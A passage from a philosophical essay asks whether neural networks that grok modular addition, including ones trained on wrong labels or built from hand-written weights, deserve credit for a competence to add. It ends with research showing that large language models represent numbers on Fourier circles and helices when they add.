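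Accuracy can jump without such a change because it counts only right and wrong answers. Suppose that for every test pair, the right answer's logit starts 2 points below the highest wrong one and gains 1 point on it every 1,000 epochs. Accuracy will be zero for 2,000 epochs and then rise to 100%, even though the gap between the logits changes at the same rate throughout. This cannot be the whole explanation for Nanda and colleagues' network, because its excluded loss shows that it came to answer the training pairs in a different way. But someone who saw only the accuracy curve could not rule it out.

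Kernel-type models, which make predictions by comparing a new input with their training examples, are a less clear case. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) studied grokking on modular arithmetic in such models, which learn without backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues also report grokking in a model that is not a neural network. These models may well be competent at the task once they answer new pairs reliably. They show that a delay can occur with more than one mechanism, and that whether a late success is creditable depends on how the model produces it.

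A delay is mainly evidence about training. It shows that the system could fit its examples before it could handle new cases, and that training kept improving it after its training score had stopped rising. Varma and colleagues do not expect these stages to separate so cleanly in larger models, where many mechanisms of different efficiency contribute. Competence does not require a delay. If one child understands carrying on the first day and another recites memorized sums for a month before understanding it, their teacher has no reason to give the second child more credit for the next sum.

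## Telling computed answers from memorized ones

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

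Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters and its internal processes do not.

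Block's conversation machine is only a thought experiment, because by his rough estimate it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. A lookup table for addition modulo 113 needs only 12,769 answers, or about 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes). The table and the grokked network give the same number for every pair, so their behaviour cannot show that only the network adds. If the network deserves credit for adding and the table does not, the reason must be how they arrive at their answers.

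### The range of a competence

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and a machine without intelligence can still have a competence. A complete table, for instance, has a competence to recall answers. But one right answer cannot show whether a system recalls or adds. Gómez Alonso points out that dispositions come in degrees, and that the degree depends on a wide range of cases. For example, two people may be equally likely to lose their temper in one situation even though only one of them is short-tempered.

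The spread of right answers distinguishes the network at epoch 1,400 from the finished one, and it can also reveal an incomplete table. In a parable on the website Read the Sequences, experts enter sums into pocket calculators by hand, for starting values from zero to one hundred. A user could find where such a table ends by typing 101. This test can't detect a complete table for addition modulo 113, because the task contains no numbers outside the table.

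The finished network has the same limits as the complete table. It adds only modulo 113, takes exactly two numbers, and has no token for 113 or 200. To add three numbers, someone would have to run it twice and enter the first result as an input the second time, which works equally well with the table. Block grants that people could probably converse indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas his machine would run out of strings. Similarly, a person who can carry digits could add longer numbers with more paper. The network resembles Block's machine here, because extra time would not enable it to add any new pairs.

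### The network and a complete table

If Song and Ye's estimate of storage per weight applies to the network, its weights could hold about twice what the complete table needs, so its size is no evidence that it computes its answers. The network differs from a table in how its answers depend on one another. Someone could change the table's entry for 55 + 71 without affecting any other entry. The network instead stores one position for 55 on each circle, so moving 55 would affect its calculations for all 225 pairs that contain 55.

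The table and the network also differ in where their answers come from. Somebody had to supply all 12,769 answers in the table, but researchers supplied only about 3,830 of the network's. They did not supply 13 as the answer to 55 + 71, for example. Block relies on a similar difference to answer the objection that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its makers. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce replies that nobody had thought of.

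The network and a memorized table differ in more than the origin of their answers. Block notes that his machine's strings could in principle come into existence without programmers. Suppose a random process filled in a table for modular addition and got every entry right by chance. The table would then be perfectly reliable, though nobody had supplied its answers. But its correct entry for 55 + 71 would have nothing to do with its correct entry for 55 + 72, so its accuracy would consist of 12,769 separate coincidences, whereas a single explanation covers the network's accuracy on all the pairs.

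Philosophers would call such a table a mimic, which Gómez Alonso describes as something that would respond as if it had a disposition but lacks the basis for it. The table has the basis for recalling sums but only mimics a competence to add. Someone who thinks that only outputs matter will say that the table adds too, and that this 11-kilobyte file is as good an example of competence as the grokked network. The case for the network as a better example therefore depends on Block's principle that the process matters, but not on the claim that the network is intelligent. Block thinks that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, which a network that only adds pairs of numbers hardly has.

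### Four answers from one network

If the process matters, the same network can be right through different competences at different times. Suppose that 20 + 30 is a training pair, and that 55 + 71 is a test pair whose reverse, 71 + 55, is also missing from the training data. The phases that Nanda and colleagues measured suggest the following picture:

| Pair and epoch | Memorizing mechanism | Generalizing mechanism | Likely output |
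|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 at 1,400 | supports 50 | absent or very weak | 50 |
| 20 + 30 at 9,000 | supports 50 | supports 50 | 50 |
| 55 + 71 at 9,000 | adds noise | supports 13 | a wrong number |
| 55 + 71 at 14,000 | mostly gone | supports 13 | 13 |

At epoch 1,400, the network reaches the correct answer, 50, through a competence to recall rather than by luck or by adding. It can answer its training pairs without the key frequencies at that point, so the rotations cannot be responsible for the answer.

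At epoch 14,000, the answer 13 manifests a competence to add, because the network has no stored answer for this pair in either order and depends on the key frequencies for new sums. The third premise of the argument for credit, that the network's right answers manifest its competence to add, is about answers like this one. The two answers at epoch 9,000 are harder to judge because both mechanisms are active then.

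### When both mechanisms support the answer

The answer 50 at epoch 9,000 is probably overdetermined, meaning it has two causes and either would have been enough. The usual example is a window hit at the same moment by two stones, each heavy enough to break it. The simplest test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it, and this test fails in such cases. The window would still have broken if only one stone had hit it, so by this test neither stone broke it. Applied to the network, the test would imply that the answer came from neither mechanism, although nothing else in the network could have produced it.

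In overdetermination, two causes both contribute to an effect that either could produce alone. This differs from a case where one cause produces the effect before the other can. If one of two stones thrown at a window arrives first, it breaks the window and the other flies through the hole. In the network, recall and the adding mechanism both contribute to the same logits, and there is no answer until the network has added up their contributions. The adding mechanism therefore still contributes to the answer even when recall alone would have been enough.

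Yang uses a method that can handle such cases. Removing one part of a network at a time, as Yang points out, does not divide up effects that depend on several parts together. Yang instead calculates Shapley values, which average what each part contributes over every order in which one could add the parts. For the answer 50, score the network 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that each mechanism would be enough alone:

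- If the memorizing mechanism comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the generalizing mechanism adds nothing.
- If the generalizing mechanism comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the memorizing mechanism adds nothing.

Each mechanism therefore has a Shapley value of ½, whereas removing one at a time would suggest that both contribute 0.

A value of ½ divides up an effect but does not settle what the answer manifests. It seems best to say that it manifests both competences. A pupil who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 while also working it out is right through both memory and calculation. It would be odd to deny the pupil credit for calculating just because memory would have given the same result. But an overdetermined answer is weaker evidence of a competence to add than one that only that competence could have produced.

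Even after the network generalizes, its right answers on training pairs may be partly computed and partly memorized. In Yang's networks, the damage from removing the main frequencies from the first attention layer grew after generalization, by 2.79 bits per pair on unseen pairs but only 1.09 bits on training pairs. Losing one bit roughly halves the probability of the right answer. Yang concludes that the frequencies matter more for unseen pairs but not exclusively for them. Stored information could explain why the damage grew less on training pairs. Right answers on unseen pairs are therefore safer examples for arguing that the network deserves credit.

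### When the memorizing mechanism prevails

At epoch 9,000, the network usually gets 55 + 71 wrong, so there is no success to credit. But the generalizing mechanism already supports the correct answer, 13. Philosophers use the term "mask" for something that stops a disposition from showing without destroying its basis. A glass wrapped in styrofoam, for example, is still fragile, although it won't break when it falls. Gómez Alonso treats drunkenness as a mask for the ability to drive. The noise from stored answers might similarly mask an existing competence to add.

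Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* gives a reason to doubt this. It discusses Saul Kripke's puzzle, drawn from Wittgenstein, about what makes it true that someone follows the rule for addition and not a different rule that fits the same answers. One response is that the person has a disposition to add, and other dispositions mask it when the person makes a mistake. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of the interfering dispositions are always fairly permanent and part of the person. Styrofoam is not part of the glass, and anyone can remove it.

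The stored answers at epoch 9,000 are part of the network and would remain if training stopped. This makes the comparison with a drunk driver imperfect, because a driver sobers up without learning anything, while the network loses its stored answers only through further training, which also strengthens the generalizing mechanism. Handfield and Bird's objection therefore seems right for this stage. The network contains a mechanism that could add, but as a whole it is not yet competent, because it would fail on most new pairs.

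Even at epoch 9,000, the network may get some test pairs right. It could do so in two ways, with the same output in either case. The noise might be weak for a particular pair, so that the generalizing mechanism determines the answer. That answer is apt, like an archer's good shot during a lull in the wind. Or the generalizing mechanism might be too weak to produce the answer, and the noise might favour the right number. The answer would then be lucky, like the shot that a second gust blows back on target.

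### How to settle a single pair

Nanda and colleagues' published curves for restricted and excluded loss cannot show whether a particular answer was computed or memorized, because they are averages over many pairs. Suppose the excluded loss is 2.3 at some epoch. Without the key frequencies, the right answer might have a probability of 10% for every training pair, or 1% for half of the pairs and almost 100% for the other half. In the second case, the network would still get half of the answers right from stored information alone.

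A researcher could settle a particular pair by splitting its 113 logits into the contribution of the key frequencies, K, and the contribution of everything else, R. For the right answer s and any rival c,

logit(s) − logit(c) = [K(s) − K(c)] + [R(s) − R(c)]

If the first bracket is positive for every rival answer, the key frequencies alone are enough to give the right answer. If the second is, the rest of the network alone is enough. If both conditions hold, the answer is overdetermined. If only the first holds, the answer comes from adding, and if only the second holds, it comes from recall or lucky noise. If neither holds and the answer is still right, it depended on both contributions.

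Suppose that for 55 + 71 at epoch 9,000, the key frequencies raise the score for 13 by 3 points relative to 40, while the rest of the network raises the score for 40 by 5 points relative to 13. Then 40 scores 2 points higher than 13. If the rest of the network raised 40 by only 1 point relative to 13, then 13 would score 2 points higher because of the key frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues released their code and saved versions of their network from training, so this test would take little work. It is imperfect because stored answers spread over all frequencies also contribute slightly to the key ones. As a check, a researcher could repeat the training run without the pair 20 + 30 and see whether the network still answers 50 at epoch 9,000. That would show what a nearly identical network can do without the stored answer, but not what produced the answer in the original network.

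### Networks that learned wrong answers

A network could output 50 for 20 + 30 by memorizing the answer or by computing it, so the output doesn't show which it did. But if the training data gives the answer as 87, memorizing produces 87 and computing still produces 50. Researchers have run this experiment on many pairs at once, and some of their networks learned both the wrong labels (the answers given in training) and the rule.

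*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) trained a network of 500 neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels, about 1,650, replaced by random numbers. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network learned nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also correctly added nearly 100% of the test pairs, which it had never seen.

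To find out how one network could do both, Doshi and colleagues gave each neuron a score for periodicity. The score is high if a few frequencies account for most of the neuron's weights, and low if the weights are spread over many. The neurons fell into a group with high scores and a group with low ones. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and tracked three kinds of pairs:

| Neurons removed first | Mislabelled training pairs (wrong labels repeated) | Correctly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
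|---|---|---|---|
| Least periodic | fewer and fewer | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high |
| Most periodic | still most of them | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |

The low-scoring neurons thus produced the wrong labels, and the high-scoring ones did the addition. Without the least periodic neurons, the network presumably gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs, since it still added unseen pairs correctly.

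The result for correctly labelled training pairs is the most useful for the question of credit. The network could have stored these answers too, so that both memory and the rule would have produced them. But accuracy on them fell when the periodic neurons were removed, even though the network could still reproduce the wrong labels. It seems to have stored mainly the labels that the rule got wrong and computed the rest. This makes sense, because storing an answer that the rule already provides does little to lower the loss. The result may not carry over to the network of Nanda and colleagues at epoch 9,000, which had stored its training answers before it learned to add.

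With enough weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' network first learned all the training labels and the rule, then stopped reproducing the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the training labels fell from 100% to about 65%, the share that was correct, while its accuracy on test pairs stayed at 100%. It now gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs, although it had been trained only on wrong answers for them. Few of its neurons still had low scores. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, gave a similar result but left the memorizing neurons in place. The network learned to reduce their outputs and amplify those of the periodic neurons.

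*Probability-Signature Dynamics* compares four strengths of weight decay on modular addition with 10% wrong labels, training on 80% of the table:

| Weight decay | Wrong labels | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | about 0% right |
| 0.0001 | learned | almost 100% right |
| 0.0005 | forgotten | nearly all right |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails |

Without weight decay, this network learned the wrong labels but no usable rule, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network learned the wrong labels and a usable rule. A network that repeats a wrong label therefore may or may not be able to add, and we have to check its answers to other pairs to find out.

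### Mechanisms that share neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that memorization and computation are not always clearly separate. They trained networks of up to 4,097 neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, about 5,100 training labels were wrong and fewer than 1,300 were right. After 200,000 epochs, the networks answered unseen pairs poorly, as if they had not learned the rule.

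Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and deleted the others. The filtered network answered almost all test pairs correctly. A network made from the deleted waves still reproduced most of the wrong labels but did poorly on new sums. Training had produced the rotations even with four wrong labels for every right one, but the waves that stored wrong labels had obscured them.

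The filter uncovered a relation that was already in the weights. It turns any set of weights into waves, but those waves can add two numbers only if the starting points for the inputs sum to the starting point for the answer. The filter doesn't change the starting points, and in a network trained with 30% wrong labels they nearly satisfied this condition. In networks that had learned to subtract, the difference of the two input starting points matched the answer's instead.

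Liu and Lu also changed how the neurons in trained networks respond to their totals. The neurons normally replace negative totals with zero. When the neurons instead squared their totals, or replaced positive totals with zero, the networks did as well as before on test pairs, and often better, but repeated fewer wrong labels. The stored labels therefore depend more on the exact shape of the neurons' response than the addition does.

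Removing whole neurons improved accuracy on unseen pairs, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than removing waves did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by periodicity, and separately by the largest effect each could have on the output, and kept the set that performed best. They conclude that the ability to add is spread across neurons that also store wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues may have found a cleaner separation because a smaller share of their labels was wrong, or because their neurons square their totals. Either way, a mechanism does not need neurons of its own, and a researcher who only removed neurons from Liu and Lu's networks would underestimate how much of the rule the networks had learned.

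The order in which a network learns its labels is not a reliable sign of the mechanism either. Liu and Lu found that early in training, a network learned the wrong labels slightly faster than the ones that fit the rule. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* suggests this happens because random labels repeat some numbers within a row, whereas in a correct table every number appears exactly once in each row. With repeated labels, one adjustment to the weights can improve several answers at once, before the network has learned anything about addition.

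Similar results exist outside modular arithmetic. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), small language models learned four-digit addition from data with some wrong labels. Even when the models gave a memorized wrong answer, they kept their mechanism for adding and relied on it to produce that answer. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes deep networks that fit wrong labels and do badly on new cases, although their middle layers retain a surprising amount of information that would help with those cases. It also cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

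### What a wrong label shows about credit

The hardest test for the third premise is a network that repeats a wrong label even though it can compute the right sum. Doshi and colleagues' network trained without regularization repeated the wrong labels it was trained on, but it was right on nearly all test pairs and on the correctly labelled training pairs, which together make up over 80% of the table. If it has a competence to add, it does not exercise that competence when it answers the mislabelled pairs, so a network can have a competence without exercising it in every answer.

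Handfield and Bird's objection applies here too, because the stored labels are a permanent part of the network. The network may follow a rule that agrees with addition except on about 1,650 pairs, rather than have a competence to add that the labels mask. Its outputs fit both descriptions, as in Kripke's puzzle. The removal experiments favour the masked competence, because the periodic neurons compute sums without exceptions and the exceptions depend mainly on other neurons. No single process in the network corresponds to the rule with exceptions.

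Whether a network has a competence to add also depends on how much the stored labels interfere. Doshi and colleagues' network adds reliably enough to meet Sosa's definition of a competence. Liu and Lu's networks with 80% wrong labels do not, since they often get even unseen pairs wrong. Their weights contain the rule, but they add reliably only after a researcher edits the weights.

The networks that gave true sums for mislabelled pairs are unusually good evidence of computation. An ordinary test pair is simply missing from the training data, but training pushed the network towards a wrong answer for each mislabelled pair, and the network still gave the right one. Only about a third of the mislabelled pairs also appeared in the training data in reverse order with the correct label, so the network could have memorized the right answer only for those. With enough weight decay, it gave the true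 sum for nearly all the mislabelled pairs, so it must have worked out the others using the rule it had learned from other pairs.

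## Whether the credit belongs to the network

A network that gives the true sum for a mislabelled pair must have computed it. But a pocket calculator also computes its sums, and people tend to credit the engineers who designed it when it gets them right. If the network is no different, the fourth premise of the argument for credit, that the competence is the network's own, is false.

### The calculator objection

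The objection runs as follows:

1. A calculator's right answers come from a stable procedure for adding.
2. The credit for those answers belongs to the calculator's makers, not to the calculator.
3. The network does not differ from the calculator in any way that matters to credit.

Therefore, the credit for the network's answers does not belong to the network.

One reply is that the makers and the machine can both deserve credit. A teacher may deserve credit for how well a class adds, but each right answer is still the pupil's. Engineers could likewise deserve credit for a good design while each sum manifests the calculator's own disposition to add. Sosa's definition allows this, since it requires the basis of a competence to reside in whoever has the competence, wherever that basis came from. Sosa also credits people with what they see, though they did not design their own eyesight.

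This reply saves the fourth premise but undermines the fifth, that no other case is as well evidenced. Engineers understand calculators completely, so the evidence about them is at least as good. Keeping both premises requires a relevant difference between the network and the calculator, and the obvious candidate is that the network learned to add.

### Weights written by hand

To see how much learning matters, we can compare a trained network with one whose weights a person wrote down. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for such weights. The network has a single layer of neurons and no attention. For the numbers a and b, each neuron receives the total

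cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

It squares this total and passes the result, multiplied by cos(wc + φ₃), to each candidate answer c, where w is 2πk/P and φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the starting points of the three waves. Squaring the total multiplies the two cosines together, which produces a wave in a + b. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, multiplying that wave by the output weight gives the Clock score plus several unwanted waves. These mostly cancel across many neurons because Gromov chooses φ₁ and φ₂ at random.

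This network adds without training, yet training leads to nearly the same weights. In the networks that Gromov trained, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered closely around zero. These trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training adjusts the starting points so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random starting points. Their weights were also less tidy than the formula's.

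Suppose both networks are large enough to get every pair right. They then have the same disposition and almost the same mechanism. If a competence is a present disposition with a basis in the system that has it, both networks have the competence, so anyone who credits only the trained network must hold that its history makes the difference.

It is hard to maintain that credit depends on a network's training, because weights can be copied. Fuentes and colleagues studied the public weights of Nanda and colleagues' network, and a computer that loads those weights has never trained anything. It would be odd to credit the original network but not the copy. Perhaps the copy inherits the history of its weights, but a network whose weights arose by pure accident would have no training history.

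Philosophers discuss a similar case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson that a lightning strike creates by chance. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, is inclined to deny that Swampman has knowledge. But whether Swampman can add is a separate question. He would answer 126 to 55 + 71, and his brain would produce the answer by the same processes as Davidson's.

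Learning does affect who else has a claim to the credit. The hand-written network is right because Gromov worked out the trigonometry. But Power and colleagues did not know what procedure their networks had learned, so they could not have supplied it. Some of Gromov's own networks also learned to do things the formulas could not, such as multiply, for which Gromov had no formula. For the square of a sum, (a + b)², the formula gets only about 51% of the answers right, because squares generally have two square roots and the formula can use only one. The trained network's weights respond to both roots.

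Still, the network does not earn the credit just because nobody else has a claim to it. Nobody designed the course of a river, but a river earns no credit for reaching the sea, because reaching the sea is not something a river can succeed or fail at. Conversely, Nguyen's reordering of the numbers suggests how to write weights for multiplication by hand, but this discovery did not make a network that had already learned to multiply any less competent.

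### Whether training gives the network an aim

Sosa's scheme applies only to performances with an aim, but the aim can be unconscious, like a heart's. On a common view in philosophy, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how this idea extends to neural networks. Suppose a frog's nerve cells fire when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the cells represented whatever makes them fire, they would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Firing at a bee is a mistake only if the cells have the function of detecting flies. A history of selection can give them that function, and learning counts as such a history. Some artificial systems might also get their functions from their designers' intentions.

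Both machines can therefore have an aim. The calculator's comes from its engineers, and the trained network's comes from its training. The hand-written network also has an aim, which comes from Gromov. Training makes the trained network's aim more like a heart's, though researchers still chose the table it had to learn.

The network's aim is less obvious. Training rewarded it only for matching the labels of about 3,830 pairs, not for adding in general. If matching those labels is its whole aim, its answer to a pair outside that set, such as 55 + 71, is a by-product. The mislabelled training pairs of Doshi and colleagues make the aim even harder to identify. If the label for 20 + 30 is 87 and the network answers 50, it has added correctly but failed at what training rewarded.

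A better answer assigns functions to mechanisms. The periodic neurons kept their weights because their outputs often matched the labels, and the outputs matched because they were the right sums. A function acquired this way can extend to new cases. A frog's ancestors met a limited number of flies, but its nerve cells have the function of detecting flies that no frog has met. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that, because a language model's training rewarded prediction, the model only predicts text. They call this the redescription fallacy. It would be a similar mistake to infer that a network only matches its training labels.

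On this view, the function of Doshi and colleagues' periodic neurons is to add and the function of the others is to reproduce wrong labels, so a network with both has conflicting aims on the mislabelled pairs. Nanda and colleagues' network has no such conflict, because all its labels were right. Training therefore seems enough to give that network the kind of unconscious aim that Sosa's scheme allows.

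### Character and responsibility

Some virtue epistemologists would deny credit to both the network and the calculator. Linda Zagzebski, who devised the case of Mary and her husband, defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person". A virtue in this sense includes a motive, such as delight in discovering the truth, as well as reliable success. The word "acquired" fits the trained network better than the calculator, but neither has motives. Zagzebski does grant simple knowledge to young children and animals, as long as they use their senses much as an intellectually virtuous person would. That concession hardly applies to the network, because it has no desire to get anything right.

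The philosopher Gary Watson objects to treating responsibility as mere causation because doing so obscures the difference "between persons and automata". In his view, conduct is attributable to agents only if it expresses their own commitments, which makes them answerable for it. Riggs uses "attributable" more loosely. A chess grandmaster who easily beats her nine-year-old son deserves no praise, but the win is attributable to her because she did not win by luck. The network's answers could be attributable to it in Riggs's sense, but not in Watson's, since it has no commitments and nobody can ask it to justify them.

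Sosa writes that the virtues whose exercise constitutes knowledge require "not love but competence", since a person can pursue knowledge solely for its technological payoff. The network cannot assess its own chances of success, so its answers could at best be animal knowledge, the lowest of Sosa's grades, which requires only the unreflective use of a reliable faculty. Judgment of a higher grade requires weighing the risk of error, as a careful observer does when suspending judgment at dusk about whether a car is black or dark blue.

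Brogaard argues that Sosa cannot keep motivation out of the higher grade. In one of her examples, a pilot called Harry is supposed to check the fuel tank himself, but he is in a hurry and asks his co-pilot, who correctly tells him it is full. Harry has animal knowledge that the tank is full, but he lacks the higher grade because he did not care enough about the risk of being wrong. If Brogaard is right, Sosa and Zagzebski disagree less about human judgment than they seem to, but this does not affect the lowest grade.

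The fourth premise is therefore defensible only in a modest sense. The competence is the network's own because its basis is in the network, its function comes from the network's training, and no person supplied the procedure. This requires more than causing the right answer, which a lucky fault could also do, but much less than Watson or Zagzebski would require.

### Competence without belief or knowledge

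Even in people, competence does not always involve belief. Brogaard describes a driver who takes the usual exit on the way home without noticing. The driver knows how to take the exit but, according to Brogaard, does not know he or she is taking it, because the information guiding the steering never reaches the parts of the brain that form beliefs.

The network probably has no beliefs either. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a language model's state to resemble a belief. The state should be accurate and fit together logically with other such states, researchers should be able to decode it by the same method across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its outputs. The ten quantities from which the grokked network computes its logits are accurate, and the network uses them. The other two conditions barely apply, because the network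 handles only one subject and cannot represent the thought that 55 + 71 is not 14. If it has no beliefs, it has no apt beliefs, and so no knowledge in Sosa's usual sense.

Some philosophers use weaker notions of knowledge for machines. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant large language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities and distinguish from the "worldly" knowledge that people have. If small networks can have instrumental knowledge too, the grokked network may have it simply because it can add.

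Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge lies between having a rule written down, as in a program's database, and merely behaving as the rule requires. Davies sets three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs that are alike in meaning share a property that determines how the system processes them.
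- A common cause inside the system produces all the outputs that follow the same pattern.

A network that has memorized its examples fails the last condition, because each answer has its own cause. Budding suggests using interventions to tell such a network from one whose answers share a common cause.

Budding does not discuss modular addition, but the grokked network fits the account well. For example, it computes the answer for every pair that adds up to 13 through roughly the same ten quantities. It may fit even better than a language model does. Budding has to relax Davies's second condition for language models because they represent the same word differently in different contexts, whereas the small network uses the same embedding for 55 in every sum.

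Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge. People can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and they use the rule only for language, whereas a belief can serve many purposes. One way of separating tacit from explicit knowledge depends on how much work an observer needs to find the rule, which makes it awkward for judging a machine. Gromov could read the rule off the hand-written weights immediately, but finding it in a trained network took careful analysis. This difference in the observers' tasks does not make one network better at adding than the other.

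Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers, whether large language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes. Computer scientists were more favourable, with 34% saying that current models know things and 31% saying that they do not.

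Philosophers in the survey preferred the definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue to the other four, and 62% agreed with it. This result does not support crediting machines, because Fierro and colleagues based the definition on Zagzebski's work, and their version for language models requires that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief. The survey did not ask about competence or small networks. Someone who denies that language models or small networks know anything can still accept that a small network is competent at addition.

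### Whether the network understands addition

Beckmann and Queloz go beyond calling the network competent and argue that its mechanism "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". They go through the conditions that philosophers have proposed. The mechanism connects many sums through one principle, which is true because it rests on the trigonometric identities. It replaces memorized cases and lets the network solve new ones, which many philosophers take as a sign of grasping a principle. It also meets several standards for a justified view, since it has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favours simplicity.

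Gromov's hand-written network is a good test of this argument. It uses the same identities as the trained network, unifies the same sums and gives the same answers. It differs mainly in its history, because it never had memorized cases to replace or went through weight decay. Either it also understands addition, or understanding depends partly on how the mechanism came about. A calculator's adding circuit also applies a true principle of wide scope to every sum, so if satisfying the conditions "functionally" is enough, it is hard to deny the calculator some understanding too.

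Beckmann and Queloz also describe understanding in more demanding terms, as something that helps an agent deal with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. The network can do this only within its table. A person who understands modular addition can work out that 55 + 71 would be 26 if the count wrapped around at 100, but the network has no way to represent that question. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people also strive for simple explanations, whereas the network's simplicity comes from a training rule that researchers switched on. It is safer to conclude that the network embodies the principle of modular addition than that it grasps the principle.

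### Three senses of "clearest case"

The fifth premise is about evidence, but people could also call a case the clearest because it is the most typical or richest example of competence.

The evidence of competence is stronger for the network than for a person, but no stronger than for a calculator. At most, the network is the case with the strongest evidence among machines that learned their competence.

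Othello-GPT is a strong competing example in that group. Researchers trained this language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz report that it still predicted legal moves in games that began with an opening left out of its training, even though that opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. However, Millière and Buckner cite later research suggesting that the model combines many local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than using a single procedure to track the board. The evidence for one general procedure is better for modular addition. Gromov's trained networks may be better examples than the network Nanda and colleagues studied, because they have no attention and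 one formula approximately describes all their weights.

The fifth premise is therefore plausible for networks trained on modular addition as a group, if it covers only learned competence.

The network is not a typical case of success through competence. People usually imagine a competent agent as one that tries to get something right, sometimes fails, and can do much the same in unfamiliar conditions. A person doing sums fits this description, but the network makes practically no mistakes in addition modulo 113 and cannot attempt anything else. A calculator is not a typical competent agent either, though it is a more familiar example of a machine that gets sums right. The network is well understood, but that does not make it typical, just as biologists know the fruit fly better than most other animals but few people would use it to explain what an animal is.

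The person also has the richest competence. People who can add can usually check their work, explain it, and ask for help when unsure. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallized understanding, which a system acquires in training and keeps unchanged, from fluid understanding, which lets it find a new principle for a new kind of problem. A person can have both, but the network could have only the crystallized kind, because its weights no longer change after training. The calculator has never learned anything, but it can add much larger numbers than the network can, and it can also subtract, multiply and divide.

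## How large language models add

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text rather than an addition table, and their sums do not wrap around, so 55 + 71 is 126. Researchers have nevertheless found numbers arranged on circles inside these models, much as in Nanda and colleagues' network. If large models also used the Fourier multiplication algorithm, much of the case for crediting the small network with competence would extend to them. But a model can represent numbers on circles without adding by rotation, so researchers have had to find out what role the circles play in addition.

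### Numbers on a spiral

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent numbers partly as waves. Layers of neurons mainly used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer. Attention layers mainly used fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. The mechanism depended on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

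In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, with six to eight billion weights each, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In GPT-J, the strongest fast waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also included a slow wave with a period of 100.

Different numbers can share a position on these circles, unlike on the small network's. On a circle with period 10, for example, 5, 15 and 95 are at the same point because position depends only on the last digit. A model that adds ordinary numbers therefore also needs information about their size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents size roughly along a straight line. Together, the line and the period-10 circle form a helix, with 15 one turn above 5.

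They tested whether the models use this helix by transplanting activations, the model's internal values, from one run to another, a method called activation patching. For example, one can run GPT-J on 12 + 59, replace its activations for 12 with those for 36, and see how much the logit of 95 rises. At the most effective layer, transplanting the model's own activations raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average. Transplanting only a helix fitted to those activations raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses to represent a number it is about to add. A helix fitted with the numbers in random order had no such effect.

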